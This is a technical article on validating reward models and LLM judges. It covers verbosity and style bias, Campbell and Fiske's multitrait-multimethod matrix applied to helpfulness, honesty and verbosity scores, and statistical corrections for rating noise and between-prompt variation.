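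Li and colleagues found that length had a far larger effect than the Markdown features. After the adjustment, GPT-4o-mini and Grok-2-mini fell below most of the leading models of 2024, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama-3.1-405B rose substantially. Length-controlled AlpacaEval, by Dubois and colleagues, applies a similar regression to an LLM judge's verdicts to estimate how often a model would win if its answers were as long as its rival's.

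The method is still in use. Chatbot Arena is now called Arena, and its ranking code, LMArena's *Arena-Rank*, includes an example that reproduces the style-controlled leaderboard. Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026) records two covariates added in May 2026, when the site began counting votes from ordinary chats that it had turned into comparisons. One controls for an advantage for the answer on the left, and the other for an advantage for models from the same organisation as the model that wrote the earlier turns. The data-labelling company Scale runs a competing leaderboard, and its *SEAL Showdown Tech Report* (2025) describes controls for response length, Markdown formatting and loading time.

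Position and loading time are safe to adjust for because neither makes an answer better, but greater length can. Suppose model A wins 70% of its comparisons with model B, a gap of 0.85 in log-odds, and A's answers always have $d = 0.3$, making them nearly twice as long as B's. If the weight on length, estimated from comparisons across the whole leaderboard, is 2, the regression attributes $2 \times 0.3 = 0.6$ of the gap to length. That leaves 0.25, which gives A an adjusted win rate of 56%.

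If A pads its answers, the adjustment is reasonable. But if users ask for lists of state capitals, and A's answers are longer because it names all 50 while B stops at 30, the same adjustment removes 14 percentage points that A earned by being more complete. The votes and word counts could be identical in both cases, so the regression can't distinguish them. Li and colleagues acknowledge this limit and propose randomised trials to address it.

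Including quality in the regression partly fixes this problem. If separate annotators rate each answer's accuracy and coverage, the tester can add the differences in those ratings alongside the style traits. The weight on length then shows how much length matters among answers with similar ratings. It will still be too high if the ratings are careless, because any real advantage in coverage that the ratings miss in a longer answer will show up as an effect of length. If the longer answer almost always covers more, the data will also contain too few exceptions to separate the two effects precisely.

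### Why one large audit found almost no verbosity bias

Many developers replace human annotators with LLM judges, so the same checks apply to the judges' verdicts. In *Reliability without Validity*, Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) evaluated 21 judges from nine providers, using about 541,000 judgments. They measured verbosity bias as the correlation between a judge's verdict and the difference in length between the two answers. The correlation ranged from 0.0004 to 0.0103. They concluded that sensitivity to verbosity has fallen substantially since 2023, but cautioned that they used a single judging prompt.

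Other studies have found large biases. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* padded 23 answers with reworded copies of their own list items. Every judge tested preferred some of the padded versions, though GPT-4 did so much less often than the others. Bharadwaj and colleagues tested newer judges, including Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and found that length was one of the two traits on which the judges differed most from human preferences. *Judging the Judges* (2026) found that verbosity bias varied between model families. In *BIASREDUCER* (2026), Liu, Miao and colleagues tested five reward models on pairs from Arena in which style conflicted with the human vote. Four agreed with the vote in only 20% to 36% of pairs and the fifth in 51%, where guessing would give 50%.

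Chen and colleagues explain a similar conflict by pointing to the label sets. They contrast the audit with a dataset on which a rule based only on length reproduced the labels better than a judge did. They argue that both results can be true because the length signal is in the labels, not the judge. That explanation works for their example, but not for the gap between the audit and the studies that found large biases in judges. The audit's correlation compares verdicts with lengths and doesn't use human labels, so flawed labels could not have lowered it.

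The choice of answer pairs is a more plausible explanation. All of the audit's verbosity results come from MT-Bench, where length varies along with accuracy, detail and other differences between the models. A judge that rewards padding on some questions and penalises thoroughness on others could show no overall correlation with length. Rewritten pairs hold more of the content fixed, and the Arena test deliberately selects pairs where style conflicts with the qualities people preferred. Scores well below 50% on that test are strong evidence that style can override those qualities, but the test doesn't measure how often such conflicts arise in ordinary use.

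Even so, the audit's correlations are surprisingly small. The judges matched the human votes on 79% to 85% of the comparisons that people had not called ties. Suppose the longer answer won 60% of those votes, and a judge agreed with 83% of the votes regardless of which answer was longer. The judge would then pick the longer answer about 57% of the time ($0.6 \times 0.83 + 0.4 \times 0.17$), and its verdicts would correlate with which answer was longer at about 0.13. That is more than ten times the largest value in the audit. Using the exact difference in length would change the figure, but probably not by a factor of ten. Perhaps length hardly influenced the MT-Bench votes, and Chen and colleagues' classifiers predicted them from other surface traits.

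Another possibility is an error in the calculation. MT-Bench supplied 2,391 comparisons, and in a sample of that size chance typically produces correlations of around 0.02 in either direction. All 21 values are smaller than that, and all are positive. The judges saw the same pairs, so these are not 21 independent results, but the pattern is worth checking. Norman and colleagues presented each pair in both orders, so the sign of the length difference must flip when the answers swap places. If it didn't, the two orders would mostly cancel out and every judge would appear unbiased. Norman and colleagues plan to release the individual verdicts, which would let others recalculate the correlations.

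The audit gives clearer evidence that the choice of labels affects which judge looks best. On MT-Bench, Llama 3.3 70B agreed with the human votes slightly more than GPT-5.4 did (κ of 0.465 against 0.457). On JudgeBench, whose labels record objective correctness, Llama's κ was 0.283 and GPT-5.4's was 0.606. JudgeBench is also harder, so the reversal can't be attributed to style alone. But a developer with only the MT-Bench votes would have had no reason to prefer GPT-5.4, which was far better at recognising correct answers.

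## Building a multitrait-multimethod matrix for a reward

If a reward model's helpfulness scores correlate 0.50 with people's helpfulness ratings, the model may be measuring helpfulness, or both the scores and the ratings may be higher for longer answers. Campbell and Fiske saw the same problem in psychological testing, where researchers tended to report such correlations one at a time. They proposed measuring several traits by several methods and putting all the correlations in one table. A tester can then compare the 0.50 with how strongly the model's scores correlate with other traits.

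### The 1959 design

In Campbell and Fiske's account, every test score reflects both the trait the tester wants to measure and the method of measuring it. Separating the two takes at least two traits and two methods. With three of each, every person has nine scores, and there are 36 correlations between different scores. Together with the reliabilities, they fill four regions of the matrix:

| | Same trait | Different traits |
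|---|---|---|
| Same method | Reliability diagonal | Heterotrait-monomethod triangles |
| Different methods | Validity diagonal | Heterotrait-heteromethod triangles |

The reliability diagonal shows how well each measure agrees with a repeat of itself, and the validity diagonal shows how well two methods agree on the same trait. The triangles contain the correlations between different traits, measured by either the same method or two different methods.

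Campbell and Fiske set four criteria, in this order:

1. The values on the validity diagonal are clearly above zero and large enough to be worth pursuing.
2. Each validity value is higher than the other values in its row and column of the same cross-method block. Those values link measures that share neither trait nor method.
3. Each validity value is also higher than the correlations between that trait and the other traits within a single method.
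4. The traits relate to one another in the same pattern in every triangle.

Meeting the first criterion is evidence of convergent validity, and meeting the other three is evidence of discriminant validity. In Campbell and Fiske's invented example matrix, traits A and B correlate 0.51 when method 1 measures both. The correlation drops to 0.22 when method 1 measures A and method 2 measures B. If the measures are about equally reliable, the difference is a sign of method variance.

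Campbell and Fiske found that published tests often failed the row-and-column criterion, even though it looks easy to meet, and typically failed the same-method criterion. One of their examples comes from a 1934 study by Kelley and Krey, in which schoolchildren rated one another and also took a word-association test. The children rated honesty consistently, with a reliability of 0.80, but barely distinguished it from "school drive". Their honesty ratings correlated 0.78 with their ratings of school drive and only 0.12 with honesty as the word-association test measured it.

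Psychologists still use these criteria. In *Throwing Out the Bathwater but Keeping the Baby*, Marsh, Guo and colleagues (2026) defend the criteria's logic but point out that the original version has no formal significance tests and uses raw correlations, which mix real differences with measurement error. They instead test each criterion on correlations estimated from a statistical model that allows for this error. They also describe two later additions. One is an index for the pattern criterion, calculated by listing the correlations between traits for each method and then correlating the lists. The other is a fifth guideline, that the average correlation between traits should be similar across methods.

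### Traits and methods for a reward

In a matrix for a reward, responses take the place of people. Each response in the audit set needs a score for helpfulness, honesty and verbosity from each of four methods.

| | Helpfulness | Honesty | Verbosity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human ratings | Rating from 0 to 4 | Rating of whether the confidence fits the evidence | Rating from 0 to 4 |
| Multi-attribute reward model | Helpfulness output | Honesty output | Verbosity output |
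| LLM judge | Score from its own prompt | Score from its own prompt | Score from its own prompt |
| Programmatic checks | Share of the required items present | Stated confidence compared with an answer key | Word count relative to a short complete answer |

Measuring three traits with four methods gives 12 scores per response and 66 correlations between pairs of scores. Of these correlations, 18 are validity values, which link the same trait across methods, 12 link different traits within one method, and 36 link different traits across methods.

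The matrix includes verbosity because it is the suspected contaminant. A tester could instead treat a preference for long answers as part of the method, a habit that affects all of a given judge's scores. Campbell and Fiske accept that the line between trait and method depends on the tester's purpose. Treating verbosity as a trait has the advantage of showing its correlations with the other scores in the table. Campbell and Fiske also recommend including at least two traits that ought to be independent, and helpfulness and verbosity are nearly so in the human ratings discussed below.

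Honesty is harder to measure because the ratings and checks in the table cover only overconfidence, the part of honesty visible in the text. A multi-attribute reward model trained only on HelpSteer ratings also can't fill the honesty cell, because it has no honesty output.

The scores for different traits should come from separate tasks where possible. In data that Campbell and Fiske took from a study by Borgatta, observers rated people's popularity and expansiveness in the same task, and the two ratings correlated 0.84 in one setting and 0.73 in another. When the two measures came from separate tasks, the correlations were 0.47 and 0.32. An LLM judge that scores all three traits in one reply is also rating them in a single task, so each trait should have its own prompt and call. Having different people rate different traits would be better still, though it costs more.

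Programmatic checks will leave gaps in the matrix, because a program can count how many state capitals an answer names but can't easily tell whether advice about a family quarrel is helpful. Lancaster University's description of the technique says that the need to measure every trait by every method has limited its use, and suggests a modified matrix that leaves out the methods factor. But the tester needs that factor here to find out whether two scores agree because of the trait or the method. It is better to fill the whole matrix for prompts with checkable answers and report the other prompts separately, without the programmatic rows.

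### Which methods count as different

Campbell and Fiske ask for methods that the tester has no prior reason to think share method variance. Independence is a matter of degree, so the more two measures have in common, the more their agreement reflects reliability rather than validity.

Two reward models trained on the same data fall near the reliability end. In *HelpSteer2*, Wang, Dong and colleagues (2024) trained two reward models on the same human ratings, one built on Llama 3 70B and the other on Nvidia's Nemotron-4 340B. Each model has five outputs, one for each rated attribute. Agreement between the two would show that a result doesn't depend on the size or pre-training of one network. But if the annotators had overrated the helpfulness of long answers, both models could have learned to do the same, and their helpfulness scores would agree partly for that reason.

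The same problem arises if the human ratings in the matrix come from the annotators who labelled the reward model's training data, or from others following the same guidelines. Fresh raters with separately written instructions are better. An LLM judge may also share a source with the reward model. Wang and colleagues list the multi-attribute model ArmoRM among those trained on data generated by GPT-4, so a GPT-4 judge would be a poor independent check on it.

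The matrix is still useful when the methods overlap. Shared method variance tends to raise every correlation between the two methods, including the validity values, so a tester can't take a high validity value at face value but can still check whether the validity values are higher than the other correlations. If two models both mistake length for helpfulness, one model's helpfulness score will also correlate with the other's verbosity score, and the tester can detect this with the row-and-column criterion.

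For *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, Contreras (2026) collected 2,500 responses from 25 language models. Three LLM judges rated all the responses on verbosity and four other traits, 151 people rated a subset, and a program counted words. Across the 25 models, the judges' verbosity ratings correlated 0.87 with word count, while the human ratings correlated 0.44. A tester who had only the judges and the word counter would see excellent convergence, even though a judge that mostly tracks word count is measuring length rather than verbosity.

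Contreras reads the difference as evidence of the judges' known verbosity bias, but much of it could be noise. The averaged human ratings of verbosity had a reliability of only 0.31, which limits their correlation with any other measure to about 0.56. A correlation of 0.44 is nearly four-fifths of that maximum. A safer conclusion is that, as with the essay readers, agreement among judges can't reveal a bias they share.

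### An invented example

The matrix below uses invented values to show how each criterion works. Its two methods are human ratings (H) and a multi-attribute reward model (M). Reliabilities are in brackets and validity values are in bold.

| | H helpfulness | H honesty | H verbosity | M helpfulness | M honesty | M verbosity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| H helpfulness | (0.75) | | | | | |
| H honesty | 0.45 | (0.70) | | | | |
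| H verbosity | 0.10 | 0.05 | (0.85) | | | |
| M helpfulness | **0.50** | 0.38 | 0.45 | (0.95) | | |
| M honesty | 0.45 | **0.35** | 0.40 | 0.80 | (0.95) | |
| M verbosity | 0.15 | 0.05 | **0.75** | 0.60 | 0.55 | (0.95) |

If the audit set has 1,000 responses, a correlation of zero would have a standard error of about 0.03, so all three validity values are far above chance and the matrix passes on convergence. There is no fixed threshold for "large enough", but the model agrees with people much better about verbosity (0.75) than about helpfulness (0.50) or honesty (0.35). A developer who stopped here would probably report that all three outputs work, though the honesty output could be improved.

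The row-and-column criterion gives a different result. It compares each trait's H-M correlation with the four other correlations in the same row and column of the H-M block.

| Trait | Validity value | Comparison values | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 0.50 | 0.45, 0.15, 0.38, 0.45 | Passes narrowly |
| Honesty | 0.35 | 0.38, 0.05, 0.45, 0.40 | Fails three of four |
| Verbosity | 0.75 | 0.15, 0.05, 0.45, 0.40 | Passes easily |

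The model's honesty score fails to distinguish honesty from helpfulness or verbosity. It correlates 0.35 with people's ratings of honesty, but 0.45 with their ratings of helpfulness and 0.40 with their ratings of verbosity. With 1,000 responses, the 0.05 gap between honesty and verbosity could be chance, but a score that measured honesty should correlate much more strongly with honesty ratings than with verbosity ratings. The 0.10 gap between honesty and helpfulness is about 3.4 standard errors, by a standard test for correlations that share a variable, but it would be only 1.5 with 200 responses. Campbell and Fiske warn that sampling error can produce occasional exceptions of this kind, and their own sample of 124 people was small enough for that to matter.

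Helpfulness passes only narrowly, because the model's helpfulness score correlates 0.50 with human ratings of helpfulness and 0.45 with human ratings of verbosity. Even with 1,000 responses, that 0.05 difference is only about 1.4 standard errors.

Only verbosity passes the same-method criterion. Its correlation between the human ratings and the model's scores (0.75) is higher than its correlations with the other traits within the human ratings (0.10 and 0.05) and within the model's scores (0.60 and 0.55). Helpfulness passes within the human ratings, where its highest correlation with another trait is 0.45, but fails within the model's scores, where it correlates 0.80 with honesty and 0.60 with verbosity. Honesty fails in both. Most of the tests that Campbell and Fiske examined also failed this criterion, so the result for helpfulness wouldn't be alarming by itself.

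The pattern criterion needs care. Among the human ratings, helpfulness and honesty are the most closely related pair, followed by helpfulness and verbosity, then honesty and verbosity. The model's scores have the same order, and the index that Marsh and colleagues describe is 0.997, almost perfect agreement. But the average correlation is 0.20 among the human ratings and 0.65 within the model, so the matrix badly fails their fifth guideline. The two triangles that link H and M also disagree. When people rate the first trait in each pair and the model scores the second, the correlations are 0.45, 0.15 and 0.05, in the same order as above, which is much like the human pattern. With the roles reversed, they are 0.38, 0.45 and 0.40, and the index against the human pattern is −0.64. An index based on three correlations is too crude to rely on, but here it helps identify which part of the table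 to examine.

The model's helpfulness score correlates 0.45 with people's verbosity ratings, but people's helpfulness ratings correlate only 0.15 with the model's verbosity score. If people also rewarded length, the second correlation should be much higher, so verbosity mainly affects the model's helpfulness score, not people's helpfulness ratings.

If we regress the model's helpfulness score on the human ratings of helpfulness and verbosity, with all variables standardized, the weights are 0.46 for helpfulness and 0.40 for verbosity. Among responses that people rate as equally helpful, one that is a standard deviation more verbose would score 0.40 standard deviations higher on average. Training a policy on this score would therefore reward longer answers nearly as strongly as more helpful ones, at least over the range of responses in the audit set.

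The model may be judging helpfulness more accurately than the human raters. Raters who skim may miss useful detail in long answers, in which case some of the model's correlation with verbosity reflects real quality. Two methods aren't enough to settle this, but the programmatic count of required items could serve as a third. If that count correlated more strongly with the model's helpfulness score than with the human ratings, the human ratings would look like the weaker measure.

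When the two methods agree only weakly on a trait, as they do on honesty, Campbell and Fiske list three possible explanations: neither method measures the trait, only one does, or the trait isn't a single thing. The last is quite plausible for honesty. Human raters may be judging whether an answer sounds overconfident, while the model may have learned to reward disclaimers. Splitting honesty into narrower traits, such as factual accuracy and calibrated wording, might be more useful than retraining the model.

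### Rewards with a single score

Most reward models return one number, so they can't fill the three rows that a method normally has, one for each trait. The tester can still add the score as a single row and correlate it with the other methods' measurements of each trait.

If the reward model in the example had only its helpfulness output, the remaining row would contain correlations of 0.50 with human helpfulness, 0.38 with human honesty and 0.45 with human verbosity. The tester could still check convergence and compare the 0.50 with the other two values, but would lose the high correlations among the model's own outputs, which provide most of the evidence of method variance.

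Human ratings of helpfulness and verbosity correlate at 0.10. If the reward were related to verbosity only because helpful answers are slightly more verbose, we could estimate its correlation with verbosity by multiplying that figure by its correlation with helpfulness, which gives about 0.50 × 0.10 = 0.05. The actual correlation is 0.45. For honesty, the same calculation gives 0.50 × 0.45 = 0.23, while the actual correlation is 0.38. Noise in the helpfulness ratings would change the expected values somewhat, but not nearly enough to explain the gap for verbosity.

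A tester could also get separate scores from a single-score model by probing its internal representations. *Probing Preference Representations* (2025) tests whether a reward model's representations encode six attributes, including helpfulness, correctness and verbosity. However, a probe only shows that information is present in the network, and the final score may not depend on it. A model could represent correctness very well and still base its reward on length, so the probe scores can supplement the row for the reward itself but can't replace it.

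If a reward model has many outputs, the matrix needs a row for the combined reward as well as for each separate output, because a policy would train on the combined reward. ArmoRM, for example, produces 19 labelled scores and combines them into one reward with weights that depend on the prompt.

### What HelpSteer and HelpSteer2 show about human ratings

The invented human ratings distinguish the three traits fairly well. Real ratings are more mixed. Wang and colleagues report how the other ratings in HelpSteer2, and in the original HelpSteer, correlate with helpfulness:

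| Correlation with helpfulness | HelpSteer | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Correctness | 0.853 | 0.943 |
| Coherence | 0.635 | 0.498 |
| Complexity | 0.236 | 0.181 |
| Verbosity | 0.256 | 0.060 |
| Characters in the response | 0.195 | 0.085 |

Except for the last row, these are correlations between different traits measured with one method. Such correlations are one of the fragments that Campbell and Fiske found in the literature instead of full matrices.

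A correlation of 0.943 means that helpfulness and correctness ratings share 89% of their variation. Wang and colleagues attribute the rise from 0.853 to the stronger models that wrote the HelpSteer2 responses. They reason that nearly all of these responses were coherent, so helpfulness depended more on factual accuracy. The definitions also overlap, since correctness in these guidelines includes coverage.

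The raters may also have formed one overall impression and recorded it on both scales, an example of halo. *Poolwise* (2026), a study of how to evaluate reward models, puts the single-rater reliability of HelpSteer2 ratings at 0.62 for helpfulness and 0.63 for correctness. Averaging three raters would raise both to about 0.83. If raters' errors on the two scales were unrelated, the scales couldn't correlate much above 0.83 even if helpfulness and correctness were the same thing. The reported correlation of 0.943 is higher, which suggests that the errors are related. The calculation is approximate because the published reliability and correlation may not use exactly the same annotations.

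The correlation alone can't show how much each explanation contributes, but adding a second method could. If an automatic fact check agreed clearly better with the correctness ratings than with the helpfulness ratings, the raters would be distinguishing the two to some extent. Until someone runs such a check, it is safer not to count these ratings as measures of two separate traits. A reward model trained on them gets little information about how the traits differ, and if its helpfulness and correctness outputs correlate at 0.94, it may just be reproducing its labels. The invented model's correlation of 0.80 between helpfulness and honesty is more worrying, because people's ratings of those traits correlate at only 0.45.

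Wang and colleagues conclude from the figure for verbosity that it influenced helpfulness ratings less in HelpSteer2 than in HelpSteer, and that reward models trained on HelpSteer2 can learn that verbose answers aren't much more helpful. That is a reasonable reading, but the datasets also differ in other ways. The average response grew from 497 characters in HelpSteer to 1,493 in HelpSteer2, and the average verbosity rating rose from 1.53 to 2.00 out of 4. If the original responses were often too short, extra detail would have helped more in HelpSteer than in HelpSteer2. At least three annotators rated each HelpSteer2 response, compared with one in HelpSteer, and they rated the two responses to a prompt one after the other.

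The correlation could also be near zero if annotators marked down both terse and rambling answers, so the tester should plot average helpfulness at each level of verbosity before concluding that the traits are unrelated.

The choice of responses affects the whole matrix, as the coherence ratings in HelpSteer2 show. They averaged 3.64 out of 4, with less spread than in the original HelpSteer, and their correlation with helpfulness fell. When a trait hardly varies, its correlations shrink, even if raters can judge it well. Campbell and Fiske consider uneven restriction of range particularly hazardous because it can make one trait look less valid than another. An audit set for a reward therefore needs both honest and dishonest responses, and both terse and padded ones, even if the current policy rarely produces some of them.

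*Poolwise* gives a reliability of 0.44 for a single rater's verbosity ratings and 0.26 for coherence. If each rater had a reliability of 0.44, it would take about seven raters per response to reach the invented 0.85 for verbosity in the example. A tester with only one or two raters should expect lower validity values than the example shows, even for a good reward model.

### Earlier matrices for language models

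No published study appears to have built a full matrix for a reward model. The closest thing to the within-model block comes from a weak source, *Do Reward Models Encode What Their Labels Claim*, a draft post that an automatic filter on the forum LessWrong rejected. It reports that, across 1,600 responses, ArmoRM's helpfulness and correctness outputs correlate at 0.943, safety and honesty at 0.863, and complexity and verbosity at 0.773. If these figures hold up, they suggest that several of the model's 19 labels describe much the same score. Without human ratings of those responses, the post can't show whether the model confuses the traits or the traits really do go together in that dataset.

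Researchers have built fuller matrices for related measures. In *Evaluating Evaluation Metrics*, Xiao, Zhang and colleagues (2023) used the design to examine scores for summaries written by 17 summarisation systems. Three experts had rated each summary for coherence, consistency, fluency and relevance. Xiao and colleagues added scores from G-Eval, which prompts a language model to act as a judge, using both GPT-3.5 and GPT-4.

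Even the experts had trouble separating coherence from relevance. A single expert's ratings of the two correlated at 0.65 to 0.71, nearly as high as the correlations between different experts' coherence ratings (0.69 to 0.81). The GPT-4 judge separated the two less well. Its coherence and relevance scores correlated at 0.90, compared with 0.69 for the experts' combined scores.

The GPT-4 judge meets the row-and-column criterion for consistency and relevance but not for coherence or fluency. Consistency has a validity value of 0.72, and its comparison values are no higher than 0.65. Relevance passes narrowly, at 0.76 against 0.75. Coherence fails because the judge's coherence score correlates 0.65 with the experts' coherence ratings but 0.75 with their fluency ratings and 0.75 with their relevance ratings. These correlations seem to be across the 17 systems, and with so few systems a difference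 of 0.10 could easily be chance. The evidence that the judge cannot distinguish coherence from relevance is stronger than the evidence for the exact order of the values.

The same matrix offers a small check on the argument about independence, because the GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 judges come from one developer and used the same method. Their correlations with each other on the four traits were between 0.51 and 0.69, no higher for any trait than the GPT-4 judge's correlations with the experts. A common origin is a reason to suspect shared errors, but it doesn't guarantee them.

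Work on personality tests for language models applies Campbell and Fiske's criteria most explicitly. In *Personality Traits in Large Language Models*, Serapio-García, Safdari and colleagues (2023) gave 18 models two questionnaires, of 300 and 44 items, that measure the same five traits, such as extraversion and agreeableness. A model normally has only one set of answers, so they simulated 1,250 respondents per model by combining 50 short biographies with different instructions and response formats. They then calculated the correlations across these respondents.

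Larger, instruction-tuned models did best. For Flan-PaLM 540B and GPT-4o, scores for the same trait on the two questionnaires had an average correlation of 0.90. The row-and-column criterion held for all five traits in Flan-PaLM 540B but only three in Flan-PaLM 8B. The base Llama 2 models, which were not instruction-tuned, had average correlations of about zero.

GPT-3.5 Turbo's results show why convergence isn't enough. The average correlation between measures of the same trait was 0.84, which looks excellent on its own. But it was only 0.28 higher than the average correlation between measures of different traits, and Serapio-García and colleagues required a difference of at least 0.40.

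The two methods in this design are too alike, because both are questionnaires answered by the same model. Contreras compared a questionnaire with a less similar method, human ratings. In that study, 25 models answered a questionnaire about their own behaviour, covering traits such as caution and verbosity, and people then rated what the models wrote in ordinary conversations. The questionnaire passed the usual internal checks, with reliabilities of at least 0.93, but its average correlation with the human ratings was 0.09.

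The two studies used different questionnaires and mostly different models, so the second doesn't refute the first. Serapio-García and colleagues also found that prompting a model towards a given personality changed the social media posts it wrote. But the contrast still matters when choosing methods for a reward, because two LLM judges, or two reward models trained on the same ratings, are like two questionnaires. They can agree closely even when human ratings of the same responses differ from both. In Contreras's study, for example, the models' descriptions of their own responsiveness correlated 0.53 with the LLM judges' ratings and 0.18 with people's. The difference was only just significant (p = 0.04, with no correction for multiple tests), but it remained after Contreras controlled for length and formatting.

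## Correcting the matrix for noise, halo and pooled prompts

Random error in the ratings makes the correlations in a raw matrix too small. Differences between prompts can make them too large or give them the wrong sign. Halo, the effect of a rater's overall impression of a response on each rating, can also raise the correlations between criteria. It is the hardest of these to identify, because good responses tend to be good in several ways at once.

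### Noise in the ratings

If people's helpfulness ratings are partly random, even a perfect reward model can't agree with them fully. Rönkkö and Cho (2022), in *An Updated Guideline for Assessing Discriminant Validity*, give the standard correction for attenuation, which is the weakening of a correlation by measurement error:

$$r_{\text{corrected}} = \frac{r_{XY}}{\sqrt{r_X \, r_Y}}$$

Here $r_{XY}$ is the observed correlation, and $r_X$ and $r_Y$ are the reliabilities of the two measures. In the invented matrix, human helpfulness ratings have a reliability of 0.75 and the model's scores 0.95, so the agreement on helpfulness rises from 0.50 to $0.50/\sqrt{0.75 \times 0.95}$, or about 0.59. The same correction to the other values linking people (H) and the model (M) gives:

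| | H helpfulness | H honesty | H verbosity |
|---|---|---|---|
| M helpfulness | **0.59** | 0.47 | 0.50 |
| M honesty | 0.53 | **0.43** | 0.45 |
| M verbosity | 0.18 | 0.06 | **0.83** |

Honesty rises from 0.35 to 0.43 but still fails three of its four comparisons in the row-and-column criterion. The model's honesty score is still more closely related to people's ratings of helpfulness (0.53) than to their ratings of honesty. Helpfulness still passes, and its lead over verbosity grows from 0.05 to 0.09.

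Noise in the human ratings also doesn't explain why the model gives long answers higher scores. Correcting for this noise in the earlier regression raises the weight on helpfulness from 0.46 to 0.52 and the weight on verbosity from 0.40 to 0.42.

Noise can also make two measures look more distinct than they are. In one of Rönkkö and Cho's simulations, two questionnaires measured exactly the same construct. Each had three items, which were so noisy that the total scores correlated at only 0.41. The corrected correlation averaged close to 1, but its standard deviation was about 0.17 across samples of 250, so the correction is no substitute for better ratings. Because an ordinary confidence interval for a corrected correlation is hard to calculate, Rönkkö and Cho suggest resampling the data many times and recalculating the correlation each time.

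The reliability to use in the correction depends on whether the test is about one reward model or its training recipe. A fixed reward model whose scores repeat exactly has a reliability of 1, which gives a corrected agreement on helpfulness of 0.58. For the training recipe, reliability is measured by comparing the model's scores with those of a second model trained in the same way. In *Poolwise*, small reward models retrained with the same configuration disagreed about the order of 15% to 19% of response pairs.

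It is risky to estimate reliability from how well the items on a checklist agree with one another, though this is the usual shortcut. *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* (Zhu, 2026) shows why. Claude Haiku 4.5 marked 180 short science answers against checklists of ten claims. Its verdicts had an internal consistency of 0.522, while error-free verdicts had 0.523. Both figures were low because the answers didn't differ much in overall quality. In simulations with the judge's error rate held at 4.72%, changing how much the answers varied in quality moved the coefficient from 0.01 to 0.68.

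The judge's totals correlated 0.92 with the error-free totals. Putting the two consistency figures into the attenuation formula would "correct" this to 1.76, which is impossible. The formula assumes that the errors in the two measures are unrelated, but both totals used the same checklist items. The formula gives 1.13 for the HelpSteer2 ratings of helpfulness and correctness, where the raters' errors also seem to be related. Sampling error alone can push a corrected value above 1, but is unlikely to do so with about 20,000 responses. A formula can't fix the problem of related errors, but using independent raters for each trait would.

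Corrected correlations help to show what a score measures, but a policy trains on the actual score, including its noise, so a tester should report the raw correlations too.

### Correlations within and across prompts

Suppose a reward model scores three answers to "Is 91 a prime number?" and three complete answers to a request for all the state capitals, and it prefers the shorter answer every time.

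| | Words | Reward | Reward after adding 3 for the first prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is 91 prime? | 10, 20, 30 | 3, 2, 1 | 6, 5, 4 |
| State capitals | 110, 120, 130 | 6, 5, 4 | 6, 5, 4 |
| Correlation within each prompt | | −1 | −1 |
| Correlation across all six answers | | 0.79 | −0.16 |

Best-of-n sampling would keep the shortest answer to each prompt, but a tester who pooled the six answers would find a correlation of 0.79 between length and score and conclude that the model rewards length. The pooled correlation is positive only because the second prompt needs longer answers and those answers also happen to score higher.

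Those higher scores may be meaningless, because the Bradley-Terry loss ignores any constant added to all the scores for one prompt. In the last column, adding 3 to the scores for the first prompt turns the pooled correlation negative but leaves every comparison within a prompt unchanged. The constant also cancels out of the formula for the optimal policy, because it multiplies the weight of every response to that prompt by the same factor.

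*Poolwise* found that differences between prompts accounted for 34% to 64% of the variation in reward scores on HelpSteer2 for six open reward models, while the estimate for human ratings was about zero. If human ratings have no between-prompt variation, pooling prompts multiplies their correlation with the reward by $\sqrt{1-s}$, where $s$ is the reward's between-prompt share. A correlation of 0.50 within prompts would then appear as 0.41 for the model with the lowest share and 0.30 for the one with the highest, and a tester could mistake that gap for a difference in validity.

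The remedy for pooled prompts is to subtract each prompt's average from every measure in the matrix, including the human ratings and word counts, before calculating the correlations. This uses up one degree of freedom per prompt, so if 1,000 responses come from 250 prompts, the within-prompt correlations have roughly the precision of 750 independent responses.

The reliabilities must also be calculated within prompts, because removing real differences between prompts leaves the rating errors in place. In the original HelpSteer, about 26% of the variation in helpfulness ratings lies between prompts. If a single rating has an overall reliability of 0.62 and the differences between prompts are real, its reliability within a prompt is $(0.62-0.26)/(1-0.26)$, or about 0.49. Using 0.62 instead would correct a within-prompt correlation too little.

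Whether to centre the scores depends on how the developer will use the reward. For best-of-n sampling or reinforcement learning, only comparisons within a prompt matter. If the developer filters a dataset by keeping the highest-scoring responses overall, differences between prompts matter too. *Poolwise* tested this with six models by keeping the top 30% of 1,512 HelpSteer responses. Responses selected by raw reward had an average human helpfulness rating of 3.20 to 3.33, compared with 2.83 for random selection. *Poolwise* then subtracted each prompt's average reward, calculated from a separate set of responses. This changed no rankings within a prompt, but it lowered the average rating of the selected responses by 0.07 to 0.33, depending on the model.

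A training experiment in the same work showed that the better model for one use can be the worse model for the other. One reward model learned to match each prompt's average rating and the differences between responses, while another learned only the differences. The second ordered slightly more within-prompt pairs correctly (76.1% against 75.3%) but selected a set of responses rated 0.118 points lower. A matrix for a filtering reward should therefore show pooled and within-prompt correlations separately, since either could be good while the other was poor.

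### Splitting trait from method with factor models

Centring and noise correction still leave traits and methods mixed together. Factor models try to separate them by treating each as an unobserved variable, or factor, that affects several scores. For trait $t$ measured by method $m$, the score is

$$y_{tm} = \lambda_{tm}T_t + \gamma_{tm}M_m + e_{tm}$$

where $T_t$ is the trait, $M_m$ is whatever the method contributes to all its scores, and $e_{tm}$ is error. If all the variables are standardised and traits are unrelated to methods, the squared loadings $\lambda^2$ and $\gamma^2$ give the shares of variation from each. A helpfulness score with loadings of 0.6 on helpfulness and 0.7 on the judge that produced it would be 36% trait, 49% method and 15% error.

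The correlated-trait correlated-method model allows traits to correlate with other traits and methods with other methods. Marsh and colleagues consider it the closest match to Campbell and Fiske's reasoning, but it often fails in practice. The software may find no stable solution or return impossible results, such as negative error variances. This happens even with data simulated to fit the model.

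Some matrices contain too few correlations to estimate the model. The invented matrix has three traits and two methods, which give 15 correlations between different scores, but the model would have to estimate 16 unknowns: 12 loadings, three correlations between traits and one between methods.

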